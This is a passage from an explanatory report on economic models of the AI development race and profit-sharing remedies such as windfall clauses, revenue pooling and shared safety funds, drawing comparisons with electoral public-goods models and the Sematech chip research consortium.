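| None | – | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 75% |
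| 10% | 80 cents | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 73% |
| 50% | 80 cents | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 55% |
| 79% | 80 cents | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 50% | Nothing | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 75% |

The pledge can leave the leader better off. Without one, the leader has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 1. If it pledges 79%, it is certain of 0.84, because it no longer has to take safety risks to stay ahead.

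But a small pledge does little. A developer with a $2 trillion profit would owe about 10% under the schedule above, and a pledge of that size lowers the chance of a disaster by only two percentage points. Bova and colleagues suggest that developers might find even a pledge of the entire windfall reasonable, because a windfall is so unlikely. Investors who value a developer mainly for its small chance of enormous profits would probably disagree.

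### Who would sign, and who would want to leave

In the model, bitter rivals are more willing to sign, because their race is more dangerous and they have more to gain from a truce. In one example, two teams whose skill can range from 0 to 2 must decide whether to pledge the whole prize before they know who is ahead. At an enmity of 0.5, signing benefits them on average if a donated dollar is worth at least 58 cents to them. At an enmity of 1, the threshold falls to 29 cents. With five teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is 33 cents.

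Hostility between teams could still make a pledge less effective. The model leaves out teams that would rather have a disaster than see a rival win. A team that distrusts its rival may also dislike the causes the rival would support, and if it sees the donated money as worthless, no pledge makes the race safer. Bova and colleagues note that the value of the donation depends on how the clause selects the recipients. Giving all signatories a say in that selection could therefore affect safety as well as fairness.

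Under Bova and colleagues' formulas, the leading team may often want to back out of the clause after learning who is ahead, although they also argue that this would be rare. Suppose the two teams with an enmity of 0.5 have pledged everything and value a donated dollar at 60 cents. The winner then gets 0.6 for certain. Without the clause, it would expect more than 0.6 whenever its lead exceeded 0.3, which happens in about 72% of races. In those races, the leader would want to drop the clause and the other team would want to keep it. The clause therefore needs a court that can hold the winner to its promise, and a company with a windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct one.

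Developers that never sign the windfall clause could free ride on the caution of those that do. Bova and colleagues therefore propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs. But this gives each developer a veto, and a new competitor could enter after the others have signed.

The windfall clause doesn't make a company that cares only about profit any more careful. Such a company puts no value on charity, whether the money comes from itself or from a rival, so its d is 1. Revenue sharing works even on purely selfish developers, because the money goes to them. If three of them agree to split half of the prize equally, the winner ends up with two thirds of the whole prize and each loser with one sixth. With a lead of 0.2, this raises the leader's safety from 0.20 to 0.27. Splitting the whole prize equally raises it to 1.

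None of these profit-sharing arrangements funds shared safety research. In both models, each team decides only how much of its own speed to give up, and only the winner's decision affects the danger. The models can therefore show a reduction in corner-cutting, but not whether teams would contribute to a common fund.

Emery and colleagues come closer to that question by counting the loser's safety efforts too. If overall safety depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, each team has a reason to free ride. For plausible parameter values, the danger rises as more of the safety burden falls on the loser. Windfall donations couldn't make up for the missing effort, since they would arrive only after the winner had built its AI, too late to pay for research on building it safely.

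### Paying the runner-up

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calculates how much of the prize the loser would have to receive. Two players can each deploy an advanced AI now or wait while safety research continues. The prize is V, deploying costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and an unsafe one costs each player D. If the loser gets a share S of the prize, the expected payoffs are

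first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

Both lose D in a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The term therefore cancels when a player compares going first with coming second, and the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the choice. Each player prefers to go first once V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π).

For the two players together, deploying is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D) / π.

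Suppose that deploying costs 1, a catastrophe costs each player 10, and the AI is 90% likely to be safe. In a winner-take-all race, each player wants to go first if the prize exceeds 1.1, but deployment is worthwhile for the pair only if the prize exceeds 3.3. Giving the loser a third of the prize makes the two thresholds equal. If a catastrophe would cost each player 100, the loser must get about 48% for the thresholds to match.

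Tan presents the windfall clause as a way to give the runner-up a share of the winner's profits. But the version O'Keefe and colleagues proposed would give the money to good causes, so the runner-up would benefit only to the extent that it values those causes.

Even an equal split may fail if the players distrust each other. Tan shows that a player who believes its own AI is safer than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that this reason grows with the size of the catastrophe. For example, a player might think its own AI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, deploying first cuts the player's expected loss from 20 to 10. With a deployment cost of only 1, it would hurry even if it had to share the prize equally. Tan reads statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning.

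### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan uses a model of three AI companies to estimate how strongly the prize affects their speed. The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing power to put into making its AI more capable. If the companies race, they get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to about 6%. If every company also had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 54% in a race and 4% under a common rule.

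In the main version, half of what the three companies stand to earn depends on who wins. If they agreed to split part of the prize equally, that fraction would fall and the total would stay the same. Gan's results therefore also show the effect of such an agreement in the model.

| Rule | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
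| Winner gets the whole prize | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies split half of the prize equally | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Companies split the whole prize equally | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule on research | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research. The companies accept it partly because the model doesn't count what they earn from customers along the way, so a long delay costs them less than it would in reality.

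If the companies already had to count all the danger they create for one another, removing the contest would close only 39% of the gap between racing and the common rule, rather than over 90%. The contest and the neglect of other companies' losses reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same reward.

Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done second. Below about 12%, impatience and the ignored danger are enough to explain the speed without the contest. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume such rapid progress, and Gan expects the relevant figure to be higher.

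Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies use half of their computing power for capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the incentive to win would have to be to explain a given speed, but not how strong it actually is.

The model implies that racing companies would cancel part of the benefit of a common safety fund by going faster, although the model includes no such fund. If shared research made all safety work 25% more productive and companies kept the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because companies respond to the lower danger by speeding up, it falls only to 66%. For larger improvements, the extra speed cancels up to a third of the gain. Sharing the prize would weaken this response, but audits and safety standards alone would not, which is also why Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026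 will slow the race.

### Competitors that take resources from safety

Gan treats the amount of safety work as fixed, so dividing the prize can't increase it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) links the prize directly to safety work, because each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) If more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes into speed and less into safety.

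When more than a critical number of firms compete, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

A smaller reward for coming first should reverse some of this shift and lead firms to spend more on safety. The model therefore supports the idea that sharing the prize increases safety spending better than Gan's model does. But each firm would do the extra spending separately. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider remedies including mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public AI project.

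Their findings also bear on how a common fund should spend its money. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, and it lowers the danger if there are few firms but raises it if there are many. With many firms, a fund that paid them grants could therefore raise the danger, because a grant for safety lets a firm spend more of its own money on speed. Paying independent researchers instead would avoid that problem.

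The models also differ on what one developer can achieve alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm credibly commits to a slower, safer approach. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three companies cut its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two would reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their computing power, and the probability of catastrophe would still be 57%. A developer that signed a windfall clause alone would probably have even less influence, because the clause would weaken only its own motive to race.

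### When rivals hold back without an agreement

Some races may slow down without any change to the prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge.

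The outcome depends on the danger h, a kind of average risk over the course of a race. It also depends on a, the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b, the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit.

- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't sustain a safe pace, because each would earn more by racing whatever the other did.
- If h lies between that value and (1 − g)a, each firm races if it expects the other to race and holds back if it expects the other to hold back.
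- If h is above (1 − g)a, holding back is stable and constant racing isn't, because a leader would gain by pausing even against a rival that never did.

In one of the paper's examples, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The example's danger of 0.9 falls between them, so the firms could reach either outcome.

The paper doesn't study revenue sharing, but its boundaries suggest that sharing could keep two firms out of a race that neither wants, though it wouldn't slow them down if they considered the danger small. If two firms at the same level pooled a quarter of their revenue, each would gain less from its own progress and lose less from its rival's. By a rough calculation, a would fall to about 1.6 and b to about 0.6. The upper boundary would drop from 1 to about 0.8, so a danger of 0.9 would now rule out constant racing. The lower boundary would stay at 0.5,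 because equal firms that advance together earn the same with or without a pool.

Safety knowledge in this model comes from outside the firms, and neither pays for it. If it advanced faster, restraint would be easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety knowledge would give up less growth by not racing. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower the boundaries to 0.4 and 0.8, provided that the risk doesn't depend on how far AI is ahead of safety.

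The companies in Gan's model, by contrast, offset part of any safety improvement by going faster. They choose their speed only once, while the two firms here can punish a rival that speeds up. A common fund may thus work better if developers can see how fast the others are moving. But if a firm can hide its newest AI for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds, and at moderate levels of danger the truce then breaks down.

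### Less innovation, or later innovation

The prospect of large profits also attracts investment in useful work. Investors who expect to share their gains with competitors or charities will put less money into AI, so some good products will be delayed or never built.

Tan replies that the harm from delay is limited, while the harm from an AI catastrophe could be unlimited. When nobody knows the true danger, it may be wise to share more of the prize than the best estimate suggests. Tan also calls the losses from delay recoverable, but some are permanent, such as the death of a patient before a treatment arrives. The strength of the reply also depends on the evidence that a delay would prevent a catastrophe, since a long delay that did nothing for safety would be pure loss.

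The windfall clause preserves useful incentives better than a general revenue pool does, because it leaves ordinary profits alone. Under the example schedule, a developer that made $50 billion in a year would give away nothing. Its incentive to build better products would hardly change, and only its incentive to seek complete dominance would weaken. A general revenue pool can't weaken one without the other. But because the clause spares ordinary profits, it also does little to slow developers that are racing for them.

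Sharing can also leave developers too reluctant to go first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early, but can also make them wait to learn from their rivals' experiments. The push to deploy early comes from first-mover advantages, which prize-sharing removes. In Tan's model, if the players split the prize equally, the first to deploy bears the whole cost and gets no more of the prize than the second. Each would then prefer the other to go first, even if the AI were safe and well worth having.

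## Why candidates for office may underfund a public good

None of the race models above includes a common fund, but a model of elections directly links the division of a prize to spending on a public good. Lizzeri and Persico (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Alternative Electoral Incentives*, compared elections in which the winner takes all the spoils of office with elections in which candidates split the spoils in proportion to their votes. In their model, candidates promised a very valuable public good more often under proportional division, but a moderately valuable one less often.

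### Two candidates and one budget

Two candidates compete for the votes of a large population. Every voter has one unit of money, which the winner can tax. A candidate can promise either a public good that costs all the money and is worth v to every voter, or money for some voters, paid for by taxing others. In real politics, the money often takes the form of pork-barrel spending on local projects, such as a bridge in one town.

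The voters are identical, know what both candidates promise and vote for whoever offers them more. The candidates keep their promises and care only about the spoils, the power and income that come with office. Under winner-take-all, a candidate with more than half of the votes gets all the spoils. Under proportional division, a candidate with 60% of the votes gets 60% of the spoils.

If v is more than 1, the public good is worth more than it costs, but a candidate who promises it can still lose. Suppose v is 1.5 and one candidate promises the public good to 1,000 voters. The other candidate can take everything from 340 of them and offer the remaining 660 about 1.52 each. Those 660 voters prefer the money, so the candidate who promised the public good loses by 660 votes to 340.

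A candidate can outbid the public good for just under 1/v of the voters, which is almost 80% when v is 1.25 and about 57% when v is 1.75. When v is above 2, a candidate can outbid it for fewer than half of the voters, so both candidates promise the public good under either rule.

If v is between 1 and 2, neither candidate can safely commit to a single plan. The public good loses to a well-aimed offer of money, but any particular offer of money is vulnerable too. A rival who could predict it would take everything from a handful of voters, offer everyone else slightly more and win nearly all the votes. The candidates therefore have to be unpredictable, like a footballer taking penalties. Lizzeri and Persico proved that each candidate promises the public good with a probability of

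- 1/2 under winner-take-all
- v − 1 under proportional division.

Both candidates are equally likely to win, so these are also the probabilities that voters get the public good. The table's last two columns, calculated from these formulas, give the average benefit per voter, counting a unit of money as 1.

| Value of the public good (v) | Voters a rival can outbid it for | Chance of the good, winner-take-all | Chance of the good, proportional | Average benefit, winner-take-all | Average benefit, proportional |
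|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Just under 80% | 50% | 25% | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| 1.50 | Just under 67% | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.75 | Just under 57% | 50% | 75% | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Above 2 | Under 50% | 100% | 100% | v | v |

The two rules do equally well when v is 1.5. Below that, winner-take-all is better for voters, but never by more than about 0.06 units each. Above it, proportional division is better, and its advantage grows to almost half a unit as v approaches 2. A voter who didn't know how valuable future public goods would be might choose proportional division, because voters lose little by it when it is the worse rule.

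Before hearing any promises, every voter would prefer a guarantee that the public good will be provided. After a candidate has won by promising money, half of the voters have been promised more than v and would oppose switching to the public good. As with the developers' levy, it's easier to agree on a rule before anyone knows who will gain from it.

Here, candidates may underfund the public good even though voters are identical, because they can target money at a majority, which they can't do with the public good. The usual textbook explanation for badly funded public goods is instead that voters disagree, so the median voter wants a different amount from the average.

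### Why the margin of victory matters

When candidates do promise money, they make the same kind of offer under both rules. Half of the voters get between 0 and 2 − v, and the other half get between v and 2. If v is 1.75, half get less than 0.25 and half get more than 1.75. Offering a voter 1.7 would waste money, because the voter would still prefer the public good, but would prefer an offer slightly above 1.75 to it. This plan ties with the public good because half of the voters prefer each.

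Suppose a candidate changes the plan to give one voter 0.25 instead of 1.75. If the rival promises the public good, the change loses one vote. If the rival promises money, that voter's choice stays the same, because the rival offers nobody an amount between 0.25 and 1.75. The change also frees 1.5 units to spend on other voters, which wins three votes on average by Lizzeri and Persico's formulas.

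Under proportional division, every vote is worth the same to the candidate. The change loses one vote if the rival promises the public good and gains three if the rival promises money, so it helps the candidate unless the rival promises the public good at least 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, the candidate has no reason to change the plan in either direction. If v is 1.25, the same kind of change frees only 0.5 units and gains a third of a vote if the rival promises money, so the balance comes when the rival promises the public good 25% of the time.

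Under winner-take-all, a candidate who wins by three points gets no more than one who wins by one point, so the size of the gain doesn't matter. Making the change for even a few voters turns a tie against an opponent who promises the public good into a defeat, and a tie against one who promises money into a victory. The two promises therefore have to be equally common, however valuable the public good is.

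This difference between the rules depends on luck playing no part in the election. If a candidate with 60% of the votes had only a 60% chance of taking office, the average payoff would be the same as under proportional division, and so would the promises. Lizzeri and Persico's winner-take-all election is therefore more like an all-pay race, in which the biggest spender is certain to win, than a lottery.

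The result holds under some changes to the model. In real parliaments, a party that loses an election can still influence policy. To allow for this, Lizzeri and Persico made a candidate's plan more likely to become policy the larger the candidate's share of the vote. The probability of getting the public good stayed the same.

Politicians can also aim some of the benefits of a public good at particular voters, for example by choosing where to put military bases. In a 1999 draft of the paper, Lizzeri and Persico studied a public good that uses only part of the budget, so a candidate can promise it and still hand out the rest. If v is 1.5 and the good uses 80% of the budget, the probability that it is provided rises from 50% to 60% under proportional division but stays at 50% under winner-take-all. Under proportional division, voters also get the good more often when they disagree more about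 its value, contrary to the textbook explanation.

Underfunding seems to get worse with more candidates. All n candidates can safely promise the public good only if v is greater than n. Two candidates could therefore both safely promise a good worth three times its cost, but five could not all do so. Lizzeri and Persico didn't work out how often five candidates would promise it, so this is only a hint about larger contests.

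### Elections decided by district

In some elections, a candidate or party wins by coming first in most districts. The US electoral college and British general elections work roughly this way. Half the votes in half the districts is a quarter of all votes, so a candidate can concentrate the entire budget on slightly more than a quarter of voters and offer each of them almost four times what an equal split among all voters would provide.

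This makes the public good much easier to beat. Lizzeri and Persico proved that candidates promise it with a probability of at most 1/2 when v is between 1 and 4, and always promise it only when v is above 4. A good worth three times its cost is certain to win a nationwide election under either way of splitting the spoils, but in a district-based election the voters get it at most half the time. (The proof doesn't establish that a stable outcome exists throughout this range when there are infinitely many voters. Lizzeri and Persico note that one exists in any finite version of the contest.)

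District-based elections also spread money less equally. If no public good is worth having, a voter can get at most 2 units in a nationwide election but up to 4 in a district-based one, where many more voters end up with less than they started with.

### Evidence from real elections

Nobody has tested these formulas directly, because that would require measuring v. Researchers have instead examined the looser claim that countries with proportional elections spend more on things that benefit everyone. A clear answer would still be only indirect evidence about the model, in which proportional division does worse when v is below 1.5.

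Persson and Tabellini (1998), in *The Size and Scope of Government*, found weak support for the claim in data from about 40 democracies around 1990. Those with majoritarian elections, in which the leading candidate in each district wins its only seat, spent about 1.5 percentage points of GDP less on education, transport and public order. This would be a large difference, since average spending on these was just over 8% of GDP, but most of the estimates were too imprecise to rule out no difference. The result became statistically significant when they left out Botswana, a majoritarian country with unusually high spending, but disappeared when they accounted for population size and ethnic diversity.

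The difference in welfare spending is larger and more robust. *Electoral Systems and Public Spending* (Milesi-Ferretti, Perotti and Rostagno, 2002) studied 20 OECD countries, mostly rich, and 20 Latin American countries. In the OECD countries, transfers such as pensions and unemployment benefits were 10 to 15 percentage points of GDP higher under the most proportional system than under the least proportional one. The average OECD country spent 21% of GDP on transfers. Government purchases of goods and services were 1 to 4 points lower under the most proportional system, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In Latin America, electoral systems had almost no connection with transfers. More proportional countries there spent about 5 points less on purchases, but this result was also too uncertain to rely on.

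Whether these findings support the claim depends on what counts as a public good. Milesi-Ferretti and colleagues use the term for purchases such as schools and police, which a government can direct to a particular region. A pension goes to every qualifying person wherever they live, but it favours the old over the young. The OECD results fit the claim well if pensions count as broad spending, but are evidence against it if pensions count as money for a chosen group.

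Persson and Tabellini have used both classifications. In their 1998 work, they classified transfers as targeted spending. They later classified welfare as broad spending, and in *Political Institutions and Policy Outcomes* (2001) they found that social transfers were smaller under majoritarian elections in a sample of 61 democracies from 1960 onwards. This agrees with the OECD results, but it supports the claim about public goods only under the later classification.

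Welfare spending might also be higher under proportional elections for reasons unrelated to campaign promises. In the model in *How Do Electoral Rules Shape Party Structures, Government Coalitions, and Economic Policies?* (Persson, Roland and Tabellini, 2003), proportional elections raise spending because they produce more parties and therefore more coalition governments. Milesi-Ferretti and colleagues still found a link between proportional elections and transfers after controlling for the number of parties in parliament, so coalitions probably don't explain all of it.

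Genicot, Bouton and Castanheira (2018), in *Electoral Systems and Inequalities in Government Interventions*, avoided the problem of classifying budgets by using local experts' ratings of how far each government's policies served the whole population rather than particular groups. Across 68 democracies from 1992 to 2013, they found no sign that policies were broader under proportional elections. In the few countries that changed their electoral system during that time, the experts rated policies as narrower under proportional elections. This evidence is not decisive either, because expert ratings are subjective and countries that change their electoral system are often going through other upheavals.

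In a 2019 version of their paper, Genicot and colleagues use a model to show that differences in turnout can reverse Lizzeri and Persico's conclusion about public goods. They describe a country in which people in one district rarely vote and people in another usually do. Under majoritarian elections, a party has to win each district separately, so the district with low turnout still gets attention. Under proportional elections, a vote counts the same wherever it comes from, so parties shift money towards the places where more people vote.

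They also cite historical evidence for such a reversal. Aidt, Dutta and Loukoianova studied 10 European countries that moved from majoritarian to proportional elections between 1830 and 1938, and found that the kind of spending usually classed as universal fell. Most other studies of government budgets that Genicot and colleagues review found the opposite, and studies of trade barriers are split. Overall, the evidence supports a link between proportional elections and larger welfare states in rich countries, but not a general link with public goods.

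### How far the result applies to companies

The comparison between candidates and AI developers that follows is an inference, because Lizzeri and Persico modelled only elections.

An election is a constant-sum contest. The spoils are fixed, so whatever one candidate gains, the other loses. Each can expect half of the spoils whether the public good is worth 1.1 or 10. Shared safety research, by contrast, protects a developer's stake even if it brings in no extra customers.

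Promising a public good attracts votes because voters get it only if the candidate who promised it wins. Customers benefit from shared safety research whichever developer they buy from, so a developer that pays for it gains hardly any sales. To attract customers, a developer does better to spend on features that only its own customers get, which are the commercial equivalent of money aimed at chosen voters.

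Candidates and developers also take different people into account. People who never use AI can still vote for protection against an AI catastrophe, so candidates have to compete for their votes, while a developer that cares only about profit ignores them. In the worked example with a public loss of 2,700, the first unit of money in the safety fund saves the public and the developers about 57 in total, of which only 5.7 goes to the developers.

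A return of 57 is far above the threshold of 4 for district-based elections, so the model suggests that candidates would promise such a fund. Each further unit saves less, and the return drops below 4 when the fund reaches about 27. If candidates treated every unit as a separate project, they would promise at least that much. The developers themselves would vote for 17.9, and the social optimum is 40.9. This applies the model loosely, because its public good is a single project that takes the whole budget. It also assumes that voters know what the research is worth, which is unlikely for a rare catastrophe, and it leaves out foreigners, who would suffer from the catastrophe but can't vote.

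Lizzeri and Persico's exact probabilities and the crossing point at 1.5 don't carry over to companies, because they come from a contest over fixed spoils in which campaigning doesn't use up any of the prize. Developers spend much of their prize on racing, so a proportional split can increase their stakes by reducing that waste, as it did for the students in the experiment by Cason and colleagues. There is no obvious reason why winner-take-all would be better for a moderately useful safety project.

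Developers also face the temptation to direct money to a majority, which could affect how they run a common fund. Suppose three developers each pay 1 into a fund, and the best shared research would be worth 1.4 to each of them. Two of them could vote to give themselves grants of 1.5 instead. Both would be better off than with the research, and the third would get nothing. In a large group, a bare majority could pay its members almost 2 for every unit they put in, the same limit as in the nationwide election.

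Requiring a larger majority makes such a deal less attractive, because more members have to share the money. With a two-thirds majority in a large group, the limit falls to 1.5, and under unanimity no such deal is more attractive than research worth more than it costs. But a developer with a small stake can use a unanimity rule to keep the fund small, as in the worked example.

A better solution may be to let the fund pay only for research that every developer can use. A majority would then have much less to divide among its members. The developers could still argue about which risks to study first, and each would probably favour research on the kind of system it sells. Paying independent researchers instead of developers would also help.

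## Sematech, where chipmakers paid for common research by revenue

In 1987, 14 American chipmakers set up Sematech (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a consortium to fund common research. Much as in the worked example with three developers, each company paid according to its revenue and had one vote on the board. Economists have since studied how Sematech affected its members' research spending. Members had a motive to pay because its work helped them make chips more cheaply. AI developers mostly lack such a motive for research on catastrophic risks.

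### The rules for money and votes

Japan overtook the United States as the leading semiconductor producer in 1985. The American industry's trade association responded with a plan for a consortium of 20 to 30 members. Tech Monitor reported that each would pay 1% of its sales, raising $125 million a year, if the government matched that amount. Only 14 companies joined, but they included IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments and had about 80% of US chipmaking capacity.

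Congress agreed in December 1987 to contribute to Sematech through the Department of Defense, which worried about relying on foreign chips for its weapons. The budget was about $200 million a year, and federal, state and local governments together could pay no more than half of the research costs, according to *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. By the end of 1991, the members had paid $393 million and the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had paid $370 million, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992).

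Sematech members paid dues of 1% of their semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). Electronics companies that mainly bought chips could instead pay based on the value of their purchases. The minimum and maximum meant small companies paid a larger share of their sales than big ones.

| Annual semiconductor sales | Annual dues | Dues as a share of sales |
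|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $3 billion | $15 million | 0.5% |

Sematech defended the formula as a way to keep its largest members from dominating. An organisation of 138 equipment and materials suppliers also had one vote on the board, and DARPA attended without a vote. Members' influence was probably less equal than their votes, because companies sent their own engineers to work at Sematech's plant in Austin, Texas, and the number they could send generally depended on their dues. In September 1989 it ranged from 3 to 27.

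Members had to commit to full dues for four years and then give two years' notice before leaving. A company that joined late owed back dues for every year since the start, so it gained nothing by waiting to see whether the research succeeded.

Sematech also kept its results from outsiders at first, which made its research a club good. It licensed its knowledge only to members for two years, then to other US companies for a small royalty. Suppliers that developed equipment with its help could not sell that equipment to non-members for a year.

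### When cooperation raises research spending

Economists disagreed about whether such a consortium would increase or reduce research. *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (d'Aspremont and Jacquemin, 1988) showed that the effect depends on how much of each firm's research leaks to its rival.

In their model, two firms first choose how much research to do and then compete for customers. An amount x of research lowers a firm's own cost per unit of output by x and its rival's by βx. The spillover β ranges from 0, where the rival gains nothing, to 1, where the rival's cost falls as much as the firm's own. The research costs γx²/2, so each additional unit of research costs more than the last.

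If each firm decides alone, it does

x = (2 − β)(a − A) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)).

If the two choose their research jointly but still compete for customers, each does

x = (1 + β)(a − A) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²).

Here a is the highest price any customer would pay, A is the cost per unit before any research, and b measures how fast the price falls as the firms sell more. The two amounts are equal when β is 0.5. Cooperation increases research when β is higher than that and reduces it when β is lower.

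The threshold comes from two opposing effects. Suppose one firm's research cuts its own unit cost by $1 and its rival's by $β. The rival gains sales because its costs are lower, but loses sales to a competitor whose costs have also fallen. The net change in its sales is proportional to 2β − 1, so research helps the rival when β is above 0.5. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit and does less research than would maximise the pair's joint profit. When β is below 0.5, the rival loses more sales than it gains. Firms that maximise their joint profit take this harm into account and do less research than they would separately.

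The table shows the amounts for a − A = 100 and bγ = 4. The last column gives the best amount when customers' gains are included.

| Spillover (β) | Research per firm, deciding alone | Research per firm, deciding jointly | Best for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.4 | 7.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 26.1 |
| 0.8 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 37.8 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 14.3 | 50.0 |

Even with large spillovers, firms that decide on research jointly do far less of it than is socially optimal. If they also set their output jointly, they would do slightly more research (14.1 instead of 12.2 at a spillover of 0.8) because they would keep more of the gains. But they would sell 23% less, and pooling all revenue poses the same danger to customers.

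*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reviews models in which firms do all their research in a joint venture and share the results. In these models, firms end up with more useful research than under any other arrangement if they also agree on how much to pay, but with the least if each decides for itself, because of free riding. A safety fund that published everything and relied on donations would be closest to the second case.

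Sematech doesn't fit either case exactly. Its members paid fixed dues for common projects while competing through much larger research programmes of their own. Some chipmakers never joined, and the government paid half the cost.

### Less duplication or less research

Irwin and Klenow tried to measure what membership did to companies' total research spending, including their dues. They distinguished two hypotheses:

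- Under the "commitment" hypothesis, Sematech made companies pay for research that they would otherwise have left to others. Members' total spending should then rise, though by no more than the dues of 1% of sales.
- Under the "sharing" hypothesis, Sematech replaced work that several members had been doing separately. Their total spending should then fall.

If all 14 members paid equal dues and the government matched them, each dollar of a member's dues gave it access to $28 of research. Irwin and Klenow calculate that if a dollar of Sematech's research had been worth more than 36 cents of a member's own, members would have stopped doing their own research altogether. They still did most of their research themselves, so Sematech's research must have been much less useful to them than their own.

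The study used accounts from 1970 to 1993 for 71 US companies classed as chipmakers. Only six had been Sematech members: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron Technology, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. Many of the non-members were young companies, which often spend heavily on research before they have much to sell. Irwin and Klenow therefore adjusted for each company's age, its usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide changes.

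After these adjustments, membership was associated with a drop in research spending, as a share of sales, of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points. A drop of 1.4 points implies that the members in the sample would have spent about $2.5 billion on research in 1991 without Sematech, instead of $2.2 billion. The study's main estimate, a reduction of about $300 million a year, comes from this difference. Irwin and Klenow concluded that sharing explained the results better than commitment.

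Membership probably reduced spending somewhat, but the $300 million figure is a rough guess. When Flamm and Wang reran the original data and code, one estimated fall shrank from 1.04 points to 0.01, although a version that gave more weight to large companies still showed a fall of 1.53. They also found that 12 of the 71 companies neither made nor designed chips, and another 10 designed chips but left the manufacturing to others. Most of their own estimates, which used more companies and data up to 1998, still pointed to a fall, but with very wide margins of error.

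Members may also have spent less because they stopped repeating one another's work, in which case they lost nothing. But Flamm and Wang point out that firms can spend less because they coordinate, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin predict when spillovers are small. Some evidence suggests that they were small. In a separate article, *Sematech* (1996), Irwin and Klenow recall their earlier finding that most of what a chipmaker learns from production stays inside the company. If research leaked no faster than production knowledge, members might have cut work that would have benefited customers.

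Productivity data could help show whether members cut duplicated research or useful research, because only the loss of useful research should slow their technical progress. Irwin and Klenow looked for an effect on productivity, but the figures varied too much from year to year for them to detect one.

Sharing research can even increase total research spending. Suppose each of two companies must do preliminary work costing 60 before it can start its own project, which costs 50 and brings in 100. Neither would begin alone, because it would spend 110 to earn 100. If they split the preliminary work, each pays 80 and makes a profit of 20, so research spending rises from nothing to 160. Flamm and Wang think this describes Sematech at least as plausibly as the idea that common research replaced the members' own.

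### What the members got for their dues

The members' accounts were mostly favourable. GAO asked all 14 original members in 1992, and 13 replied. Six said they were at least breaking even, and two more said they had done so for the first time in 1991. Two, Harris and LSI Logic, said they had received less than they expected, and three gave no overall answer. Irwin and Klenow cite a press report that Intel believed it had saved $200 million to $300 million in return for investing about $17 million a year. The companies had a reason to answer GAO favourably, because Congress was deciding whether to keep paying half of Sematech's costs.

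Link, Teece and Finan (1996), in *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration*, tried to calculate members' rate of return on a sample of completed projects. But the companies had never tracked the benefits consistently. When a company was unwilling to guess its benefit, the study counted that benefit as zero, so the study probably understated the returns.

A 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, used share prices instead. When Sematech announced technical progress, the shares of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose. Shares of members that only made chips, such as Intel, gained little. Some non-members' shares seemed to gain too, which suggests that part of the benefit went to companies outside Sematech.

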